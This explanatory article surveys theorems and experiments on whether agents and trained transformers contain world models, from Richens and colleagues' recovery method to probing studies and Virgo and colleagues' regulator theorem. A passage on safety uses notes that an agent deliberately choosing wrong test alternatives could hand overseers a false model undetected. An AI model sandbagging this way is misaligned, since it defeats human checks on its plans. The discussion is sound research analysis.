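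Richens and colleagues conclude that world models become necessary for agents with several sub-goals over many steps, but a long sequence of sub-goals isn't enough by itself to make them necessary. For example, a goal might require the robot to reach the kitchen eventually, then the cellar, then the roof, and so on through a thousand places. Because every state is reachable and there is no time limit, a robot that wanders at random will eventually reach each place in order with probability 1. It achieves this goal perfectly without knowing anything about the building. The door goals require knowledge because they specify what must happen at the next step after each press, so the robot cannot undo a wrong result by trying again.

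### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. In this method, the agent chooses between an unbroken run of successes and an unbroken run of failures, such as the door opening twice in a row or staying shut five times. The researchers trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. For each amount, they trained ten agents on different random histories and averaged the results.

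The average error in the recovered probabilities fell with both experience and depth:

| Maximum depth setting | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

However much experience they had, the agents failed completely on some goals (δ = 1), so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still worked. Richens and colleagues measured the greatest depth n at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4 per cent. As n increased, the average error fell roughly as 1/√n, the same rate as in the theorem.

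For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, increasing the depth from 50 to 600 hardly reduced the error. The remaining error probably comes from the agents rather than the method. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so these agents had tried each one about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 attempts gives an average error of about 0.03.

This fits a variant of the theorem that Richens and colleagues also state. If an agent performs nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs about the environment, the method recovers those beliefs, with the same bound on the error. The agents in the experiment planned with an explicit model that they had learned from experience. The method recovered this model from their choices alone. The experiment therefore tests the recovery method but not the more surprising claim that a capable agent trained without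 an explicit model would also contain a model.

### Comparison with the 1970 theorem

Richens and colleagues do not count the deterministic policy in Conant and Ashby's theorem as meaningful evidence of a model, because such a policy could be constant. Their own theorem assumes a deterministic policy for simplicity, and its conclusion is about how the environment changes.

A constant response, like the nailed shutter, fails the test. A robot that always turns left has a 3 per cent chance of success when k is 0, while turning right would give it a 97 per cent chance. The 1970 regulator has one fixed aim and can ignore every distinction that doesn't affect that aim. An agent that must pursue many goals can ignore fewer distinctions. The recovered model also includes the effects of the agent's own actions, whereas the internal model principle requires only a copy of whatever generates the disturbances.

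Representation theorems, such as Leonard Savage's from 1954, show that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it had beliefs and a utility function. Richens and colleagues argue that those beliefs need not match the real environment. One could even assign a world model and a utility function to an agent that acts at random. Their theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment instead of assuming consistent preferences, so the recovered probabilities must be approximately correct.

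### How much causal knowledge the model contains

Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. The 2025 theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals, which Richens and colleagues show requires less knowledge.

Suppose the state includes the pressure in a boiler and the reading on its gauge. The transition probabilities show how likely each combination of pressure and reading is after each action, which is all an agent needs to plan for any goal. But they generally do not show whether the pressure changes the reading or the reading changes the pressure. An agent needs to know this to keep the boiler safe if someone jams the gauge.

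Nayebi places the recovered knowledge on Judea Pearl's scale of causal questions. It covers what will happen if the agent takes an action, provided that the transition probabilities describe the effects of choosing that action, but it generally doesn't cover what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. His proof compares two lamps, each with a hidden fair coin. The first lights up whenever its coin lands heads, and its button does nothing. The second lights up on heads if nobody presses its button and on tails if somebody does. Both light up half the time, whether or not anyone presses. Suppose nobody pressed and the lamp lit up, so the coin landed heads. If someone had pressed, the first lamp would still have lit up, but the second would have stayed dark. The transition probabilities are the same for both lamps, so no agent could learn this difference from them.

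### Random policies and partial observation

The original theorem does not cover agents that act at random or see only part of the state, as real agents often do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both cases.

When the agent's choice is random, the experimenter looks for the value of k at which the agent starts to favour turning left. Cifuentes requires δ to be below 0.5 on goals of depth 2N + 1. With L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error is then at most

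√(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

For P = 0.5 and 25 attempts, this gives bounds of 0.18 at δ = 0 and 0.28 at δ = 0.4, compared with 0.10 and 0.13 for a deterministic agent. At δ = 0, the difference comes only from the method of proof, because a perfect agent can randomise only between equally good alternatives.

The limit is 0.5 because a robot can achieve that failure rate by tossing a coin, and we can learn nothing about the door from its choices. If the robot tosses a coin to decide between left and right and then does its best, it succeeds half the time, because the probabilities of the two alternatives add up to 1. Even the best possible robot can do no better than succeed every time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate on these goals is never above 0.5.

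Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when every state looks the same. A blindfolded robot that wanders and acts at random will eventually press the button in the right place ten times. The door will open each time with the usual probability, so blindness does not reduce the robot's best possible chance of success. The robot needs to know that probability only on its first turn, when it chooses the more promising alternative.

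Cifuentes acknowledges that this result is peculiar. It depends on defining the goals by the true states, so the robot can achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, and every state looked the same, a perfect agent would not need to know any transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that penalising slow success might also invalidate the theorem, because random wandering would no longer be optimal.

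The blindfolded robot could not learn the probability from experience, because it never sees whether the door opens. It could meet the standard only by luck or if someone had built the information into it. The theorem shows that any agent meeting the standard has the information, but not that the agent could learn it.

Cifuentes also needs far fewer alternatives in each goal. Ten attempts at the door can produce 1,024 different sequences of successes and failures, and the original either-or goal has to list them all. Cifuentes's goals have just two alternatives, a run of successes and a run of failures, as in the simplified method that Richens and colleagues used in their experiment. At the door, the best robot prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.343) to one opening (0.3), but prefers one opening to four failures in a row (0.240). These two choices are enough to place the probability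 of the door opening between 0.276 and 0.318.

For deterministic agents with δ below 0.5, the error with such goals falls as (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n in the original bound. This improves the result only for imperfect agents, because in a finer estimate for large n by Richens and colleagues, a perfect agent's error already falls as 1/n.

This precision comes from comparing very unlikely events. The door fails fifty times in a row with a probability of about one in 56 million, and opens fifteen times in a row with a probability of about one in 70 million. A robot with δ = 0.1 must choose the fifty failures, although it will almost certainly fail either way. The failure rate is relative to the best possible agent, so this choice matters as much under the definition as one between likely outcomes. Ordinary training would give the robot almost no incentive to choose correctly.

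### Average performance and memory

Nayebi replaces the guarantee for every goal with an average. The environment is again finite, unchanging and fully observed, with every state reachable, and policies may be random. Let δ̄ be the average failure rate over either-or goals for every transition and every k, with N attempts in each goal. One version of his bound limits the average error of the recovered probabilities to

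1.73/√N + 1.5 δ̄,

plus a term that shrinks as 1/N. (These constants come from setting an adjustable margin in the theorem to 0.25.)

Unlike the bound for every goal, this one does not fall to zero as the goals get longer. An average failure rate of 2 per cent allows an average error of 0.03, however large N is. The 20-state environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so an agent with that average error could still be completely wrong about the 40 most important ones.

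For partial observation, Nayebi avoids Cifuentes's difficulty by asking about observations instead of hidden states. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible observations. The agent bets on whether the actions will produce an observation in the set, using a separate signal that has no effect on the environment. The theorem limits how often an agent with a small average failure rate bets on the less likely outcome of a clear-cut test. For example, suppose a test is clear-cut when one outcome has a probability of at least 0.75. If half of the tests are clear-cut and the average failure rate is 2 per cent, the agent bets on the less likely outcome in at most 6 per cent of the clear-cut tests.

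Like the gambler's even bets, these answers need not reveal the underlying probabilities. Nayebi therefore adds a choice between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning. With K evenly spaced lotteries per test, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05, but an average failure rate of 1 per cent raises this bound to 0.15. If we also assume that the probabilities for a finite list of tests contain everything relevant about the past and change linearly, the method recovers the rule by which the agent's predictions should change after each action and observation. Of these results, this one comes closest to a complete predictive model under partial observation.

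Unlike Wentworth's theorem, Nayebi's memory theorem quantifies how much forgetting harms an agent's performance. It applies to pairs of histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite bets on some test, where each bet has a probability of at least 0.75 of being right. If the agent's memory merges such a pair in a fraction q of the cases tested, its average failure rate must be at least q/3. For example, an agent that merges them in 30 per cent of cases has an average failure rate of at least 10 per cent.

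Nayebi concludes from this theorem that if an agent's tasks fall into separate blocks, its memory must keep the distinctions that each block requires. He calls this "informational modularity". But an undivided memory that keeps all these distinctions also satisfies the theorem, so it does not show that the agent has separate modules. The guarantee is also weak for a rare block, because complete failure there hardly affects the average.

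Nayebi also considers environments that switch between regimes. An animal may see the same dry-looking ground in two seasons but expect digging to reach water in only one of them. Its memory must then keep track of the season, though the theorem requires only that its memory differ between the two. He compares such persistent variables to emotions, but makes clear that he is describing how an agent is organised and not what it feels.

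### Do the goals build in the answer?

An either-or goal is close to a question about a probability. An agent that turns right when k is 2 and left when k is 3 is in effect answering that the door will probably open more than twice in ten attempts, but not more than three times. An agent that answers all such questions correctly must contain the answers, so the theorem might seem to assume its conclusion.

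Richens and colleagues can reply that they did not invent the class of goals for this purpose. It contains ordinary instructions, and engineers already use the same logical language to specify tasks for robots. The proof requires good performance on only a small part of the class, and they expect many other sets of tasks would also work. The theorem also connects success at these goals to what the agent knows, and the two are not obviously the same, since one can describe the success without mentioning the knowledge.

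The maintenance robot shows the limits of this reply. Its choice between repairing the machine and fetching an engineer is a natural either-or goal, but it reveals only which option is more likely to succeed. Working out the probability of a successful repair would require many other choices between repair and alternatives of different known difficulty. A robot that works well in one factory may never face those choices, in which case it need not represent the probability. Nayebi accepts this limitation and says that what an agent must represent depends on the tasks it is tested on.

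The objection narrows the meaning of "general" but does not refute the theorem. To be general in the theorem's sense, an agent must judge well how often particular actions have particular results. An agent can succeed at long and varied tasks without this ability, as the robot that wanders through a thousand places shows.

### A recoverable model and a used model

Suppose an engineer works out the best first turn for every either-or goal and writes the answers in a table. A robot that looks up its turn in the table can meet the standard. An experimenter can recover the model, here the door's probability, from the robot's choices, even though the robot, like the control tower with its card, never calculates or consults that probability.

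Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The conference proceedings list the paper as Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), *General agents need world models*, but "contain" would describe the result more accurately than "need".

The experimenter's method turns the robot's choices into probabilities, but the information about this particular door must come from the robot. The same method works for every agent and environment that meet the assumptions, so it contains nothing about this door. The objection that the model is really in the method is therefore unconvincing. The robot's table stores enough information for prediction but has no mechanism that makes the predictions.

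The difference affects what else the agent can do. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning simple tasks could, "in principle", give an agent the knowledge it needs for tasks it never trained on, which might explain why some AI systems acquire unexpected abilities. The robot with the table has enough information to work out the chance of three openings in a row, but it has no way to use that information if someone asks for a kind of goal that isn't in the table. Generalising requires some process that applies the model to new goals, and the theorem doesn't prove that the agent has one.

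They also conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. As a claim about information, this follows from the theorem under its assumptions, but it doesn't mean that model-free training cannot succeed. If such training produced a sufficiently capable agent, the theorem would imply that the agent had acquired a model without anyone building one in. The theorem doesn't settle the practical question of whether it is easier to learn the model explicitly.

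### Which agents meet the bound

The theorem also implies a limit on what agents can achieve. Suppose a robot acts as if the door opened half the time, when the true probability is 0.3. With ten attempts and k = 4, it turns right and succeeds 15 per cent of the time, although turning left would have given it an 85 per cent chance. Its failure rate relative to the better choice is therefore 82 per cent. Richens and colleagues argue that no agent can reliably generalise to long goals in a domain where people or machines cannot learn an accurate model.

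Most real environments do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. They change over time, and many actions are irreversible, whereas the theorem requires a way back from every state. For example, a robot that has fallen down a lift shaft cannot return to the button and try again. Irreversible mistakes are often the ones that people most want a model to predict.

Testing every pair of states one by one is also impractical in large environments. An environment with only 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, and so more than a trillion pairs for each action. Richens and colleagues call for methods that scale better.

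They hope such methods will improve safety. Several proposals for controlling AI systems need an accurate model of the environment to check an agent's plans, and people may be unable to build one for a domain that the agent understands better than they do. Under the theorem, they might be able to extract the model from the agent instead, and its guaranteed accuracy improves as the agent becomes more capable.

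This proposal has at least two weaknesses. The experimenter must state the goals in terms of the environment's states, so the method can assign probabilities only to transitions that people already know how to describe. The method also assumes that the agent is trying to succeed at the test goals. If the agent deliberately chose the wrong alternatives, the method would return a false model. To detect this from the failure rate, the experimenter would need to know how well the best possible agent could do, which for these goals depends on the probabilities that the method is meant to recover.

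## Whether trained neural networks contain such models

Richens and colleagues tested agents that planned with an explicit model. Other researchers have looked for models inside networks trained only to predict what comes next. Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next token.

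### Which pasts a predictor must keep apart

In his commentary on the 1970 paper, Crutchfield draws on computational mechanics, a theory of the structure that optimal prediction requires. The theory groups together pasts that give the same probabilities for everything that might follow, and calls these groups causal states. An optimal predictor can ignore the differences between pasts in the same group, but it must distinguish pasts in different groups. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) points out that research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, arrived at the same idea of defining states by what they predict.

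Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the idea with a source that emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit, over and over. The predictor knows this rule but not where in the cycle the sequence begins:

| Tokens seen so far | Posterior: 0 due, 1 due, random bit due | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
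|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

A predictor that only had to guess the next token could treat these three pasts alike. To predict the token after that, it must distinguish them, so later tokens serve the same purpose as Wentworth's rich set of games.

A transformer doesn't meet the memory condition in Wentworth's theorem, because it can look back at every earlier token each time it makes a prediction. It could compute each prediction from those tokens without storing a posterior in any recognisable form, so only an experiment can show whether it stores one.

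### The posterior in a small network

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a source with three hidden states that emits the letters A, B and C. Here the hidden state is the system state, and the letters so far are the observation. At each position the network holds a list of 64 numbers, its activations, which every layer reads and adds to. The researchers fitted a linear probe, which predicts the posterior probability of each hidden state as a weighted sum of the activations.

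Each posterior corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. For this source the points form a fractal, and the probe's estimates reproduced it. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the probe to 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the posteriors among the inputs, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the probe's flexibility doesn't explain the fit.

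For this source, though, a linear formula converts next-token probabilities into the posterior, so a network that represented only those probabilities would have passed the test. Shai and colleagues also used a source that emits two random bits, then a third that depends on whether the first two are equal. It has 36 distinct posteriors, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the posteriors with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched distances between next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31.

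The probe recovered this structure only when applied to all the layers together. The last layer had lost some of the distinctions, as expected, since it only has to produce the next token. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) added an account of how the transformer's attention mechanism, which combines information from earlier tokens, alters the ideal updating process.

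### The posterior in large language models

The small networks had trained on the same source they were tested on. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead gave six open language models sequences from 40 hidden sources, written as long strings of letters such as F, Q and V. They had designed 30 of the sources for the study, so these are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Each sequence had 20,000 tokens. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. Probes fitted to the last 5,000 tokens recovered the posterior with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the source. Shuffled or random posteriors gave very low scores.

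Balcells and colleagues also edited the part of the activations that the probe had identified. Inserting an unrelated posterior made the predictions much worse, while their other edits left them about as good as before. This is evidence that the models use the information.

The researchers chose sources that the models could predict well, so the study doesn't show how often models can predict a source well. The largest model, with 9 billion parameters, was typically as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five tokens. The smallest was often no better than a predictor that uses only the last one. Yet a readout fitted to the activations usually predicted the next token better than the model did, so the models hold more information about the hidden state than their answers reflect.

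### Othello and the limits of probing

Much of this work follows a study of Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 grid and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves, and probes could recover the positions of the discs from its activations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) examined the same question in several language models.

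Research on Othello also showed how much a probe's result can depend on how the researcher describes the state. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network represented the board linearly when they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. Labelling discs as black or white gave different results. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher looked for the wrong description, or that the network stores the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

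A successful probe shows that information is present in a network and easy to read, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. Training may also have contributed little of that information. In a study of taxi routes described below, a probe could read map coordinates from a trained network with an R² of 0.988, but a probe on a network with random weights still reached 0.534. To find out whether a network uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes to match.

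### A taxi network's map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, doubted that accurate predictions and successful probes are enough to show that a network contains a model. They describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 places high. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

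"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" describes transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, which was represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Given a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, each network predicted the next turn. Some networks were trained only on the shortest route between two places, and others on random walks. All of them predicted legal turns almost every time. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places.

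The researchers then tested whether the network allowed the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, which they called compression. Even the random-walk network passed for only half of the states. The street map they reconstructed from its routes included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. A map reconstructed from correct routes with the same rate of random errors was much closer to the real one.

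Like recovering a model from an agent's choices, this method uses only the network's output. It therefore can't distinguish a network with a bad map from one that has a good map but has lost track of its position on it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the random-walk network has a good map and loses track of its position.

They found a pattern of activations for each intersection and tested whether the network used it. Just before the last turn of a ride, they subtracted the pattern for the taxi's real position and added the pattern for a different intersection next to the destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network then usually chose the turn that would have been right from the false position. In a smaller set of 200 cases, this edit succeeded 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for patterns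 from random intersections.

Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to moments when the signal for the current position grew weak and the patterns for other intersections interfered with it. This happened mainly late in long rides that were still far from their destination. Such rides are very rare in training, where rides started 9 moves from their goal, while the rides used to draw the map had a median distance of 32. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct position signal, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still short of a perfect 1.

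Their defence covers the network trained on random walks. The one trained on shortest paths has a much poorer map:

| Measure | Shortest paths | Random walks | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.50 | Vafa and colleagues |
| Valid rides when the tester forces a bad turn 75% of the time | 0% | 51% | Vafa and colleagues |
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% | Beckmann and colleagues |
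| Streets recovered by a probe | 23.5% | 89.2% | Beckmann and colleagues |

Vafa and colleagues' own probe had identified the current intersection from the shortest-path network's activations 91 per cent of the time. A single accuracy figure for a probe is weak evidence about the whole map, because an average over positions gives busy intersections more weight and the two teams read the activations differently.

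The network's design matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains on the taxi task from adding layers but hardly any from widening them. It also describes a training method in which the network predicts its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Of the networks Beckmann and colleagues compared, one trained this way had the most accurate streets.

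### Orbits without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law that governs them. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) to predict the gravitational force on each planet.

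The model's force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best described them in each of five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. One made the force depend only on a planet's mass, not on its distance from the sun. A comparison method that received the true masses and positions recovered the correct law.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, attribute the earlier result to fine-tuning. They repeated the experiment but left the network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On solar systems unlike those in training, the probe's estimates of force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A probe on the raw positions reached 0.45. The fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass, and they found that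 fine-tuning had erased information about speed and distance.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn a simulated supernova. The probe's estimates of energy were off by 140 per cent on average, but full fine-tuning cut this to 18 per cent by teaching the network the task from scratch. So results after fine-tuning don't prove that the original network had or lacked the information. The 2025 finding still answers a different question, how the network extends what it has learned to a new task from a few examples. But a correlation of 0.91 doesn't show that the network used forces to predict orbits.

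It may not have needed to. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained new transformers on simpler orbits. The original network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training and varied how many past positions the network could see:

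| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given a long history of positions fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, while one given only two positions had to compute the force, as Newton did. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately.

Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model, because real understanding requires the underlying mechanism. The theorems about agents guarantee only information sufficient for prediction, so a network that predicts by fitting ellipses doesn't contradict them. Such a network would fail if it had to predict what happens when a rocket pushes a planet off course, but neither team's training data contained any actions.

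### Broad goals and narrow training

The theorems assume success on a broad set of goals or decisions, but training a network to predict the next step rewards average accuracy on the sequences in its data. If the data are narrow, the network can predict them very well without modelling most of its environment. The shortest-path taxi network did not need to represent where inefficient turns lead, since no route in its data included such turns. It needed that information once testers forced it onto other streets, and forcing bad turns only 1 per cent of the time reduced the share of valid rides from 99 to 66 per cent.

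This failure is consistent with the theorems, because if success at a wide enough range of goals requires a model, a network without one must fail at some of those goals. The taxi results refute the assumption that good performance on the training task shows that a network can succeed at a wide range of goals.

Training data has the same effect in Othello. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested two of Li's networks, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal moves. Both predicted legal moves well, but only the network trained on random moves recognised when different openings led to the same board. It also kept playing legally when the researchers replaced its moves with others, while the championship network failed at once. Strong players avoid most legal positions, so their games reveal less about what the rules allow.

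The prediction task can be narrow even when the data are not. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to draw the Othello board and found that the incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. The networks tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, much as the gambler with a single even bet needs only two marks for three posteriors. Beckmann and colleagues found a milder version in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns. Early in training, the network grouped intersections by their legal turns, and it later learned to tell intersections in the same group apart.

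The sources in the belief-state experiments require more of a predictor. They are random and keep running, so a long sequence visits all their common situations, and distinctions that don't affect the next token soon affect a later one. A predictor that did well throughout would have to respond differently to almost every distinct posterior. The theory also gives the exact posterior to look for, whereas nobody can write down the posterior a language model should have about the world its training text describes.

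Large language models train on far more varied data, but that doesn't guarantee variety within any one domain. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed the arrangement. Yet its compression score was only 0.21, because when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after each set. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the score is no guide to current models, but the test shows that a system can solve every puzzle that has a single solution and still treat equivalent sets of clues inconsistently.

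## Models that an observer attributes to a regulator

Virgo and colleagues treat a model as part of an observer's description of a system, whereas researchers who probe a neural network look for a model inside it. They prove that whenever an agent regulates successfully, an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. This holds even for regulators that seem to have no model, because the beliefs can be trivial.

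### Treating a system as if it were an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. An observer who takes the physical stance works out the computer's moves from its circuits. One who takes the design stance assumes that the program works as its designers intended, and one who takes the intentional stance assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes a programme of research on "as-if" agency, which studies when the intentional stance is consistent with a system's behaviour without settling whether the system is truly an agent. Writers have long disagreed about whether a thermostat is an agent. McGregor and colleagues think a theory should explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves like one, whoever is right.

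*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) introduced the interpretation map, which assigns a belief about the outside world to each physical state of a machine. If an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the input. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) added goals, so an observer can also check whether the machine's actions are the best ones given its beliefs.

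The 2025 theorem uses a simpler kind of belief, a set of possible environment states without probabilities. The Bayesian reading of the internal model principle uses the same kind.

### Two coupled machines

The environment has a state, s, and the agent has an internal state, m. Time goes in steps, and nothing happens by chance. At each step:

- the agent gives a response that depends on its state, r = act(m);
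- the environment moves to a new state and produces an observation, (s′, x) = env(s, r);
- the agent moves to a new internal state, m′ = next(m, x).

The good set, G, contains the pairs (m, s) that count as success. It can restrict the environment, as when a thermostat has to keep a room warm, or the agent's own state, as when an animal has to keep its blood warm.

A regulating set, F, is a non-empty subset of the good set such that if (m, s) belongs to F, the next pair, (m′, s′), does too. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. This is a weak standard, since regulation has to work from only one starting pair.

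For example, suppose a room can have a temperature of 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the good values are 1 and 2. A heater that is on raises the temperature by 1, up to the maximum, and when it is off the room cools by 1, down to the minimum. The thermostat switches the heater off when it senses 2 or more, and on when it senses 1 or less. Four pairs are good to begin with:

| Heater and room now | Room next | Heater next | Still good? |
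|---|---|---|---|
| on, 1 | 2 | off | yes |
| off, 2 | 1 | on | yes |
| on, 2 | 3 | off | no |
| off, 1 | 0 | on | no |

The pairs (on, 1) and (off, 2) lead to each other, so together they form a regulating set. It is the only one, because the other two pairs lead directly out of the good set.

### Beliefs that update consistently

Imagine someone who knows only that the environment's state lies in some set B. She gives the response r and observes x. She can go through the states in B, work out where each would have led, and discard those that would have produced a different observation. The states that remain possible are

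update(B, r, x) = {s′ : (s′, x) = env(s, r) for some s in B}.

She may also forget some of what she knows, which means replacing this set with a larger one that contains it.

A belief map assigns a set of environment states, B(m), to each state of the agent. It is consistent if the agent's beliefs change as hers could:

update(B(m), act(m), x) ⊆ B(next(m, x)), for every m and x,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Virgo and colleagues obtain a belief map from a regulating set by collecting the environment states that F pairs with each agent state:

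B(m) = {s : (m, s) is in F}.

For the thermostat, B(on) = {1} and B(off) = {2}, so an observer interprets "on" as the belief that the room is at 1. Someone who believed this and turned on the heater would expect the room to reach 2. The thermostat then measures 2 and switches off, and the observer interprets "off" as the belief that the room is at 2.

Attributed beliefs can be false. If the heater is on when the room is already at 2, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 1. The room warms to 3 and the heater switches off, so the thermostat now believes that the room is at 2, which is also false. One step later the room has cooled to 2 and the belief is true. The definition allows this change of belief because the original belief ruled out a reading of 3. Updating on that reading gives the empty set, which is a subset of every set, so the condition does not limit what the thermostat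 believes next.

### The theorem and its proof

Let G(m) be the set of environment states that count as success when the agent is in state m. Virgo and colleagues call the agent a "subjective good regulator" if its belief map is consistent, B(m) is non-empty for at least one m, and B(m) ⊆ G(m) for every m, which means the agent never believes that it might be failing.

According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator with regulating set F if and only if it is a subjective good regulator with the belief map obtained from F. The proof matches the parts of one definition to the parts of the other.

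- F is never left if, for every m and every s in B(m), the next environment state s′ lies in B(m′). Sorting the states in B(m) by the observation x that each would produce turns this into the consistency condition.
- F has a member exactly when B(m) has a member for some m.
- F lies inside G exactly when B(m) ⊆ G(m) for every m.

The argument is short because F and the belief map hold the same information. F is a list of pairs, and the belief map lists the environment states separately for each agent state. The theorem shows that staying on target forever is equivalent to updating beliefs without contradiction, which is less obvious than the proof makes it look. Because the belief map only reorganizes F, the theorem doesn't reveal anything inside the agent.

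It also doesn't require the agent to be optimal or simple, as the 1970 theorem does, or to see the whole plant, as Baltieri and colleagues' account of the internal model principle does.

### What the observer chooses

An observer has to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which regulating set explains its success. The thermostat's beliefs depend on these decisions. If the observer also counts a temperature of 3 as good, there are several regulating sets to choose from:

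| Good temperatures | Regulating set | Belief when on | Belief when off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | the only one | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | the smallest | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | the largest | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

The device and the room are the same in every row. On this account, it makes no sense to ask which row gives the thermostat's real beliefs, unless the question is about something else, such as what its designer intended.

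The theorem can be applied to an environment other than the one the regulator is actually in. If a thermostat would also work in a thousand other houses, an observer can attribute a thousand different models to it, one for each house.

A device's behavior limits what an observer can attribute to it. If someone wires the thermostat backwards, so that warmth switches the heater on, every starting pair leads out of the range from 1 to 2. No regulating set then exists for the goal of staying in that range, so no observer can describe the device as a good regulator with that goal in that room. Virgo and colleagues therefore hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system, although the interpretation belongs to the observer.

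### The doorstop and the detective

A doorstop has only one state, but if it holds a door open, the theorem still attributes a belief to it, namely that the door is in one of the states in F. This belief never changes. The door will still be in F at the next step whatever happens, so a reasoner willing to forget the details could keep the same belief forever. Virgo and colleagues accept that a doorstop can be described this way, but doubt that the description should be taken seriously.

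They contrast it with a detective who searches for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left. Suppose that either the butler or the cook is guilty, and only the butler has large feet. The detective starts undecided, measures the footprints and then suspects either the butler or the cook. Her goal is to never suspect the wrong person. The regulating set pairs "undecided" with either culprit, and suspicion of a person only with that person being guilty. The belief attributed to her therefore starts as {butler, cook} and shrinks to {butler} when the footprints are large.

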